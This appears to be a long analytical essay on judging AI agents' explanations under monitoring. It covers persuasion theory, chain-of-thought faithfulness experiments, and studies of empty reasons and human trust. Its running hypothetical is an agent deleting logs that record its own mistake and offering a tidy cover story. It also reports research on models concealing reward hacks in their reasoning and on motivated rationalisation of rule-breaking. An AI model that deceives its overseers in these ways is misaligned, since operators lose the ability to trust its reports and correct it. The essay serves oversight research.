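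### Interpretations chosen after the event

A speaker who cannot hide or change the facts can still offer a convenient interpretation of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analysed this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*, where the persuader interprets data that the listener already has. In their model, the listener adopts whichever interpretation makes the data most probable.

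In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that the chance of success never changed, and who began with no idea what it was, should put the next company's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the three successes matter, which raises the forecast to 80%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the investor's view is correct. Yet the observed record has a probability of only 1.7% under that view, compared with 8.3% under the entrepreneur's story.

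The false story fits the record five times as well as the true account because it has two success rates to adjust, and because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing where the failures stopped. An investor could correct for that choice by giving equal weight to each of the four possible turning points. The false story then makes the record only 2.3 times as probable as the true account does.

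Persuaders usually face a tradeoff, because an interpretation that fits the data well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data give the listener little reason to change their mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of someone who claims that a single successful free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James. Free throws are common and players like James are very rare, so the claim fits the facts badly.

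An agent under suspicion mostly avoids this tradeoff. Misbehaviour is rare, so the monitor initially believed the agent was innocent, and the agent only has to restore that belief. An explanation that makes the whole episode look ordinary does this and also fits the evidence well. Longer records also help the agent, because they give it more points at which to claim that something changed, and its sessions can run for hours.

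Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't come up with their own interpretations and don't account for the persuader's freedom to choose one after the event. They report that their main results still hold, at least in outline, when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders. Facts that allow only one reading constrain a persuader more than scepticism does. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) shows that if the data already establish that one thing caused another, a sender cannot persuade the receiver of the reverse. For example, if the server's records show that the disk filled up because the agent wrote a huge file to it, the agent cannot persuade the monitor that it wrote the file because the disk was full.

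### Reasons written down beforehand

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. A theory accommodates evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts evidence if it fits without having been designed to. Predictivists hold that a theory gains more support from evidence it predicts than from evidence it accommodates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. After 99 tosses, both have the same theory and the same evidence for it, but the second person is far more believable about toss 100, because guessing 99 tosses by luck is extremely unlikely.

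Roger White generalized the argument in 2003. When a theory fits the data, either the theorist designed it to fit or her way of choosing theories is good at finding the truth. The fit is evidence that her method is reliable only if she did not design the theory to fit. Similarly, an agent's account may match the transcript because the agent knows why it acted, or because it read the transcript and wrote something to match.

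Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting, in which a theory fits the noise in its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers with all the data from the start. If someone can compare the two theories directly, how each was built adds no further evidence. If they can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

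The Akaike score is one way to compare theories. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parts in the theory. An extra part improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Nobody can score an agent's explanation this precisely, but the same principle applies. If an agent deleted logs, paused a backup and changed a permission, one reason that explains all three actions is better evidence than three separate excuses that each explain only one.

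A reason that the agent records before acting can be stronger evidence than one it gives afterwards, because its later actions may contradict it. Suppose the agent writes that it will delete the oldest logs until the disk is below 80% full. An innocent agent follows this plan 90% of the time. A guilty agent needs to remove yesterday's logs, so it follows the plan only 10% of the time. If the agent follows the plan, the likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence is one ninth, and the probability of guilt falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the agent gives its reason afterwards, it can describe whatever it deleted as the sensible choice, so a match between reason and action is only weak evidence of innocence.

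Giving a vague reason early does not make it stronger evidence, because a reason like "I need to tidy up this server" is compatible with deleting almost anything. John Maynard Keynes objected to predictivism because he thought that timing has no value in itself and that theories proposed in advance merely tend to have other support. A monitor can accept this, because it only needs early reasons to be a useful sign of something else.

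Reasons that an agent finds after acting can also be sound. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score. Someone calculates it from the same scores it has to fit, and this doesn't make it any less accurate. An agent does something similar when it looks up the old disk readings and reports them correctly.

Early reasons have their own weakness, which is that the speaker can fabricate the evidence for them afterward. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has already made a prediction could fabricate data to match it, while data that existed before the theory can't have been fabricated to fit it. An agent could do the same by warning of a full disk and then filling it.

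The monitor also has to know that the reason came first. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she had only accommodated, which seems to undermine the results as well as her honesty. For an agent, the reason's timestamp should come from a logging system that the agent cannot edit.

### When every system can give a good reason

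An explanation's plausibility used to be some evidence that it was true, because a good false explanation takes work. The speaker has to find a story that fits the known facts, holds up against likely objections and sounds natural. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation needed to find a persuasive message as a key part of what makes persuasion hard. More capable systems can do more of this work, whether or not the story is true.

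The table shows what follows if innocent agents give a plausible reason 95% of the time and suspicion starts at 10%.

| Guilty agents that give a plausible reason | Suspicion after a plausible reason | Suspicion after an implausible reason or none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

As guilty agents become as good as innocent ones at giving plausible reasons, a plausible reason stops being reassuring. A bad reason may stay informative for longer. Suppose 99.9% of innocent agents and 99% of guilty ones can give a plausible reason. Giving one then changes almost nothing, but guilty agents are ten times as likely to fail to give one, so a failure raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 53%. Only 1% of guilty agents would fail, however, so a monitor that relied on these failures would miss the other 99%.

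Something similar has already happened in the job market. Employers on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, used to learn something from a cover letter that addressed the job closely, because writing one took skill and effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Galdin and Silbert, presents evidence that language models disrupted this signal. The Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within minutes, so they have little information beyond the bids.

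Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of the site giving some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers. Employers also began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which the tool cannot improve.

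In *Labor market signals* (2026), however, language models helped weaker applicants most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so the applicants got no more interviews. In an interview for Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that AI can make strong candidates either harder or easier to tell from weak ones, depending on conditions. For example, if the best candidates also make the best use of AI, their applications could stand out more than before.

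That exception is less likely to help a monitor. Strong and weak job candidates differ in ability, but a guilty agent and an innocent one may be copies of the same model, equally skilled at explaining themselves. They differ in the facts they have to explain. As agents become more skilled, the plausibility of an explanation therefore stops being useful evidence sooner than its accuracy does, because a guilty agent can tell a better story without changing what is on the disk.

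### Where an explanation keeps its value

Checkable details are the clearest limit on this argument, but they help separate guilty agents from innocent ones only if a guilty agent would struggle to get them right. An agent with server access can look up the size of every file it deleted, so a correct list of sizes shows only that it had access. The error message that triggered the clean-up is more useful, because a guilty agent might have no such message to point to.

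Repeated interactions can also give an agent a reason to be honest, if operators check its explanations often enough and the consequences of lying are serious. If operators check 2% of explanations, lying benefits the agent on average unless it loses more than 49 times as much from exposure as it gains from an undetected lie. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions and has no stake in what happens to later copies may not care about its reputation.

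The operator can learn from past explanations even if the agent doesn't care about its record. If 300 explanations have been checked and none was false, the overall rate of false explanations is probably below 1%. But if only one flagged action in 100 is misbehaviour, only about three of those explanations were for misbehaviour. The record therefore shows that the system is accurate when it has done nothing wrong, but provides very little evidence about what it would say after misbehaving.

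The argument is weakest for systems that don't aim to deceive, because their innocent explanations are good evidence of innocence. Crawford and Sobel's result similarly implies that messages can convey more information when the sender and receiver want similar things. A system that doesn't aim to deceive could still be wrong about why it acted. The harder problem is that a monitor cannot assume a system has no aim to deceive, because that is part of what the monitor is trying to find out.

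### What should raise suspicion, and what should not

A feature of an explanation stays useful as a warning sign only if guilty agents can't easily remove it, so stylistic features are less reliable than features that depend on the facts.

| Feature | Should it raise suspicion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had helpful evidence and left it out | Yes | An innocent agent would usually have shown it |
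| The reason is much weaker than one the agent should have had | Yes, if this system normally gives its best reason | The missing reason may not have been true |
| Each odd step has its own separate excuse | Somewhat | A speaker can fit almost any record in this way |
| The agent gives different reviewers conflicting reasons for the same action | Yes, if they asked the same question | The true reason does not depend on who is asking, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that private, tailored stories help a persuader |
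| The agent presents a later reason as an earlier one | Yes | It makes the reason look like a prediction that the agent never made |
| The explanation is vague where the agent knows the details | Somewhat | Vagueness protects a false account from checks, though some systems are always brief |
| The explanation is fluent and well organised | No | Capable systems write well whether or not they have misbehaved |
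| The wording is clumsy | No | It reflects writing ability, which guilty and innocent copies share |
| The agent explains itself only after someone asks | No, if it rarely comments on its work | The delay reflects a habit, although the late reason is also weaker support |
| The agent lacks evidence that it had no way to collect | No | Innocent agents would lack it too |
| The agent admits a mistake or says that it is unsure | Usually not | An agent that only wants the monitor to clear it has less reason to volunteer this |

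## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A chain of thought looks like better evidence than a remark written for the monitor, because the agent usually writes it to get the task done rather than to defend itself. But it helps a monitor only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. If the agent on the log server cites a full disk in its reasoning but would have deleted the logs on an empty disk too, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if every sentence in it is true.

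*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) explains that researchers have tested two requirements under this name. Some studies check disclosure, meaning that the reasoning mentions whatever influenced the answer. Others check dependence, meaning that the answer would change if the reasoning did. An agent can meet either requirement without the other. It might settle on the deletion at once and then write down its real motive, which discloses the cause even though the decision didn't depend on the reasoning. Or it might calculate how much space to free and delete files accordingly, so that the deletion depends on the reasoning, but not mention a planted instruction that made it look at the logs in the first place. A monitor looking for a hidden motive mainly needs disclosure.

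### The hint test

Disclosure is hard to measure because nobody can simply look up why a model gave an answer. The hint test gets around this by planting a cause:

1. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The tester asks the same question again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as a note that an expert chose C.
3. If the model switches to C, the tester concludes that the hint made the difference.
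4. The tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch when a hint is added and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Questions on which the model would have picked the hinted answer anyway don't count. A few switches may happen by chance, because small changes to a prompt can change an answer. In those cases, a model that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left out a reason for its answer.

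*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing explanations with planted hints to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who attributed answers to supposed experts or arranged the correct answers to sample questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted options, but their explanations did not mention the hints. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The models' unfaithful chains of thought were longer than their faithful ones, so a monitor should not treat length as a sign of honesty.

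### Newer measurements, and how much they depend on the classifier

Both of those models are now old, and Young found that faithfulness rates vary widely between models. He tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained networks are public, on 498 questions from two standard exams. The hints included a professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, details of how a program would grade the question, and improperly obtained information. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

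The rate also depends on the type of influence. Young's models mentioned following an earlier answer of their own in 35.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any type of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured for one kind of influence is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and none of these hints closely resembles a motive to destroy a record.

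Deciding whether reasoning acknowledges a hint also takes judgement. A model might write that the professor favours C, say that it will check for itself, and then argue for C on other grounds. It has mentioned the hint without admitting that the hint influenced it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that three classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 answers, gave overall faithfulness rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a professor's opinion, the classifiers' agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 883 of these cases, a classifier that combined keyword patterns with a panel of AI judges counted the answer as faithful while a single Claude Sonnet judge counted it as unfaithful. The reverse happened in only two cases.

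The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined classifier and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Some of the gap between the 25% that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude and the much higher figures for newer models could therefore come from differences in how the teams scored the reasoning.

Where the monitor looks matters at least as much. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the model's reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately for keywords related to the hint.

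| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the final answers would have found a reference to the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for one that read the reasoning. The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained the keywords in 93% of 819 cases and whose answers never did. Young suggests that the gap is a side effect of training, which rewards good-looking answers, rather than deliberate deception, but he did not test this.

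The 88% figure probably overstates the models' candour. For some hints, words such as "source" and "evaluation" counted as references, although a model might use them for other reasons, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. Some models may also have given the hinted wrong answer without being influenced by the hint. The comparison between reasoning and answers is more reliable than either figure alone, because Young used the same keywords for both.

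### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

To test the other requirement, dependence, a researcher changes the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes too. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue from there. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science questions and 92% of general knowledge questions, but in only 20% of mathematics questions. This is weak evidence, since it comes from just 30 chains of thought from an old model. The agent also often noticed the planted contradiction and corrected it, so an unchanged answer may show that the reasoning worked well rather than that it had no effect on the answer.

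Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, instead examined models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They asked five small models four types of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and recorded each model's activations just before it began its reasoning. They averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and, separately, those that preceded a "no". The difference between the two averages gave them a probe, a simple tool for reading information out of a model's activations. They could then measure how strongly the activations on a new question leaned towards "yes".

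They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped the models most on logical deduction. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%, but made almost no difference on anachronisms. The models apparently settled easy questions before writing anything and worked out many of the harder ones as they wrote.

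A probe could pick up something that accompanies the answer without causing it, so Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models were reasoning. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. The written reasoning then changed to fit the new answer. One model that had answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly stated after the push that Messi was a basketball player and reasoned from that. In other cases, a model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. A monitor can catch both kinds of failure by reading closely, without access to activations. But when Cox and colleagues tried the experiment on a model trained to reason at length, pushes in either direction flipped few answers, so the finding may not carry over to the models that run most agents.

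A model that settles on an answer early can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half of the time. A stated reason can also be true even if the model reached its answer before explaining it. An experienced administrator who sees a full disk may know immediately that the logs should be removed and only then explain why, but the full disk is still the real reason. The danger for a monitor is that a model could give an equally tidy argument for an early decision it made for some other reason.

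A monitor can't tell which of these happened from the quality of the result. Liu and colleagues measured how far each step in a model's reasoning relied on something other than the earlier steps that supported it. This form of unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but only weakly or inconsistently with wrong answers. Even if a server runs perfectly after the clean-up, a monitor therefore learns little about whether the agent's account of the clean-up was faithful.

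### Detecting rationalisation from activations

If activations can reveal an answer before the reasoning starts, they might also reveal that the reasoning is a rationalisation, meaning an argument constructed for an answer that something else produced. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three small open-weight models. They asked each question without a hint, then again with hints pointing to each option in turn. They split the cases in which the model chose the hinted answer into those where the hint had changed its answer and those where it would have chosen that answer anyway. They removed the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, so a reader could easily confuse the arguments in one set with those in the other.

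They trained probes to tell the two sets apart, and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better. A stronger model in GPT-5-nano's place might close some of that gap. In one model, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer, although its written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

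Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, classified reasoning as faithful or unfaithful by tracking how a model's activations changed across its layers and as it reasoned. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five sets of questions, the classifier averaged 0.749 on a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on a Llama 3.1 model. An AI judge that read only the Qwen3 model's text scored between 0.44 and 0.67.

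Such a detector could prompt a closer look, but it could not settle a case. Suppose it correctly classifies 75% of faithful explanations and 75% of rationalisations, and one explanation in five is a rationalisation. Only 43% of its alarms would then be correct. Even a correct alarm would not prove misbehaviour, since innocent agents rationalise too. The detectors also need access to the model's activations, which an outside reviewer seldom has, and training examples with known causes. Adding hints to exam questions produces plenty of these examples, but nobody has a comparable set from agents known to have destroyed logs for a hidden purpose.

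### Why unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

Several researchers think that hint tests make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A monitor needs the model's reasoning to look different when the model misbehaves, but it doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached its decision. Researchers call reasoning that differs in this way monitorable. In 2025, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued that reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful.

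The argument depends largely on how difficult the task is. Following a hint only requires copying an option, so a model can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still use it. On harder tasks, the chain of thought gives the model extra working space, and the model has to write out any calculation or plan with too many steps for the network to complete internally. Leaving out those steps would hide the evidence, but the model would also lose the working it needs. METR (2025) describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which two Gemini models could not disguise their reasoning on hard science questions without a significant loss of accuracy.

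OpenAI gives two more reasons to expect training to keep reasoning informative. If developers never penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Training also favours the reasoning most useful for reaching a rewarded answer, so the text should contain thinking the model actually uses.

The experiments on dependence support the argument about difficulty. Probes were worst at predicting answers on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, and reversing a step in the reasoning changed answers mostly in mathematics. If serious misbehaviour is more like logic and mathematics than like copying a hint, low scores on hint tests are less worrying than they seem.

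But this defence doesn't fit the log deletion well. Deleting a log takes one command, and an agent would not need to reason at length to see that this prevents people from reading it. A longer cover-up would be easier to notice, because an agent that had to work out which of forty files mentioned its earlier actions, edit them consistently and keep the website running would probably have to write some of that down. A chain of thought with no sign of concealment should therefore reassure a monitor more about a complicated scheme than about a single deletion.

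The defence also depends on how models are built. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called the ability to read models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model that can work out more of a plan internally needs to write down less of it.

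### What a clean chain of thought is worth

A monitor can turn this disagreement into a number. Let f be the share of misbehaving cases in which the reasoning reveals the real motive, and assume for now that well-behaved systems never write anything incriminating. A misbehaving system then produces a clean chain of thought with probability 1 − f, and a well-behaved one always does. The likelihood ratio is

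P(clean | misbehaved) / P(clean | did not) = (1 − f) / 1 = 1 − f

A clean chain of thought multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 1 − f. In the log server case, the probability of misbehaviour given the deletion alone was 7.9%, or 220 guilty cases in 2,789. If f is 0.25, the reasoning reveals misbehaviour in 55 of those 220 cases. The other 165 are among the 2,734 deletions with clean reasoning, so the probability falls to 6.0%.

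| f | Odds multiplied by | Suspicion after a clean chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

If f is low, clean reasoning barely lowers suspicion. If f is 0.9, it lowers suspicion slightly more than confirming that the disk was full, which brought it to 1.2%. Clean reasoning still doesn't replace the disk check, because if the disk had plenty of space, suspicion would be 67% without the reasoning and 17% with clean reasoning and an f of 0.9.

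The assumption that well-behaved systems never write anything incriminating is too generous, because an innocent agent might write that it hopes nobody needs these logs. If 5% of innocent agents write something that looks incriminating and f is 0.25, a clean chain of thought lowers suspicion to 6.3% rather than 6.0%. The change is bigger for incriminating reasoning, which would have proved guilt under the original assumption but now has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises suspicion only to 30%.

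A faithfulness rate from a hint test is at best a rough guide to f, because the hints are so different from the influences a monitor is looking for. Errors in f also matter more when f is high. If two classifiers put f at 0.25 and 0.38, suspicion after clean reasoning is 6.0% or 5.0%, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision. If they put f at 0.82 and 0.95, the same 13-point gap gives 1.5% or 0.4%, nearly a fourfold difference. A monitor that relies heavily on clean reasoning therefore needs an especially accurate estimate of how often guilty reasoning is clean.

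The monitor should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If an agent's reasoning and its later message to the monitor both give a full disk as the reason for its action, the agreement adds very little, because an agent that kept its motive out of its reasoning would almost certainly keep it out of the message too. When Anthropic's alignment researchers study sabotage by AI models, they treat the written reasoning cautiously and also consider what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

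### How training makes reasoning less revealing

f can fall during training, and the model's reasoning may look better as it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

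Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

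These figures give f directly, at least for reward hacks. It fell from 0.888 to 0.636 over the training, so a clean chain of thought multiplied the odds of a hack by 0.112 at the start and by 0.364 at the end. In the log server case, where suspicion starts at 7.9%, clean reasoning would lower it to just under 1% before this training but only to 3.0% after. A monitor that measured f only before the training would therefore end up with about a third of the suspicion it should have.

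Google's experience is consistent with OpenAI's argument, because this model had an incentive to keep its hacks out of the text. But avoiding such penalties doesn't always make a model disclose what it relied on. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward, the models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. With an f of 0.02, clean reasoning lowers suspicion only from 7.9% to 7.7%. Difficulty may again explain the difference, because training keeps the reasoning that helps a model earn its reward, and a model can use a hint without writing about it.

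### Faithful reasoning that still misleads

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion already favoured, by stressing support and playing down objections. Mirtaheri and Belkin use the term for reasoning that hides the influence of a hint, but hiding an influence is a different fault from arguing in a biased way. Reasoning is unfaithful if it misreports what produced the action. Motivated reasoning may still be faithful, because the biased argument may be what led the agent to act.

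Suppose the agent on the log server caused an outage in the morning, and the logs record its mistake. Before deleting them, it writes that the disk is getting full, that error messages are mostly clutter and that the owner cares most about keeping the site running. It adds that somebody might want the logs to investigate the outage, but that this is unlikely because the site has already recovered. A probe might find no difference between this text and the process that led to the deletion, and changing the argument might well have changed the action. The agent even mentioned the outage. Yet its account presents the destruction of evidence as routine cleanup, and a monitor could easily accept it.

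Training can encourage this kind of reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that receive a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose the task is worth 10 points, the penalty is 30, and the agent can finish only by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches one violation in five, breaking the rule earns 4 points on average, while obeying it earns nothing. The monitor would have to catch more than a third of violations for obeying the rule to earn more.

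When breaking a rule earns reward, an agent does better if its reasoning tends to conclude that the rule does not apply. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, including the argument that led the agent to break the rule. Baum describes the result as treating safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what their writers wanted. The agent need not be hiding anything when it gives its excuses, because they are now part of how it decides.

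f therefore has to measure the share of misbehaving cases in which the reasoning reveals the motive and the monitor recognises it. If 90% of guilty agents write down the facts that matter, but the monitor sees through only 60% of their arguments, f is 0.54 and suspicion after apparently clean reasoning is 3.8% rather than 0.8%. More faithful reasoning would not close that gap, and neither would training models to report honestly on what they did if they sincerely believed their own excuses. The monitor has to examine the argument itself, checking whether the disk was full enough to justify the deletion, whether the agent considered clearing anything else, and whether it gave the owner's need for the logs as much weight as the owner would have.

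## How people respond to reasons, good and empty

To examine an agent's argument, a monitor must read it critically, which people do not always do. The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which a stranger asked people at a copying machine for permission to go first. The results were more limited than the popular claim that people agree to almost anything as long as the request comes with a reason, however empty. Later studies have also cast doubt on what the results mean.

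### The copying machine

The subjects were 120 adults about to use a copier at the City University of New York. Just before each one put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anybody at a copier. The rest heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the subject, and as large if the experimenter had more.

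| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues had predicted this difference. They thought that people who hear a request followed by a reason recognise a familiar pattern and agree without considering the words. When agreeing would take some effort, people have a motive to pay attention to the reason.

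The popular version of the experiment leaves out the large favours. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 50% when they heard an empty one and 62.5% when they heard a real one. An empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, and a real one raised it by another 12.5.

When 93% of people agree to a small favour after hearing an empty reason, a better reason can raise that rate by at most seven percentage points, so even the results for small favours do not show that people treat all reasons alike.

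### Small groups and later studies

The evidence for the empty reason's effect comes from very few people. When the favour was small, 14 of the 15 people who heard the empty reason agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 who heard no reason. The gap is 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 14 points.

The theory also requires the empty reason to help more with small favours than with large ones. The estimated difference is again 33 points, because the empty reason had no measured effect on large favours, but the standard error is 19 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 70 points. The benefit of a real reason for large favours is also uncertain, since it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the two experimenters, who ran half of the sessions,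 knew what the study was meant to show.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copying-machine request with different reasons. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the stranger said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt really sick. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait did worse than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the 1978 results. If people had been responding only to the presence of a reason, a selfish reason should have worked as well as any other. Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear.

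The original team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This fits their 1978 prediction, but it helps someone design a review process only if that person can tell in advance which situations make people careless.

Benassi et al. (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the original pattern of agreement but found that people were paying attention in situations that were supposed to make them mindless. They argued that agreement is a poor measure of whether somebody is thinking. For example, a person might notice that the stranger's reason is empty and say yes anyway, because waiting for five pages to be copied is little trouble. Likewise, a reviewer's decision to clear an action doesn't show whether the reviewer believed the agent's explanation, ignored it or never read it.

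### Empty and invented explanations from machines

Researchers have since tested whether empty explanations make people trust software. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a prototype nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw explanations that revealed nothing about how the app worked, and ten saw real ones.

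Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two did. Only two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. These groups are even smaller than those at the copying machine, and Eiband and colleagues reported the results without statistical tests. People who saw the "empty" version also read that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four who followed the recommendation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

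An explanation can also be detailed yet unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, called these bogus explanations and tested them on 80 people. Each person used the lyrics and a short clip to guess whether ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw predictions from what they thought was an AI system, and could change their answers. The predictions were right only half the time. Forty people also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line from each song.

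The explanations did not make people rely on the predictions more. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it disagreed with them. Seven people who read explanations switched at least once, as did ten people who read none. Yet those who read explanations gave slightly higher ratings on a trust questionnaire, which 31 of the 80 people completed. None of them remarked that some explanations described the singer's delivery, although the system supposedly had only the song's title, artist, country and lyrics.

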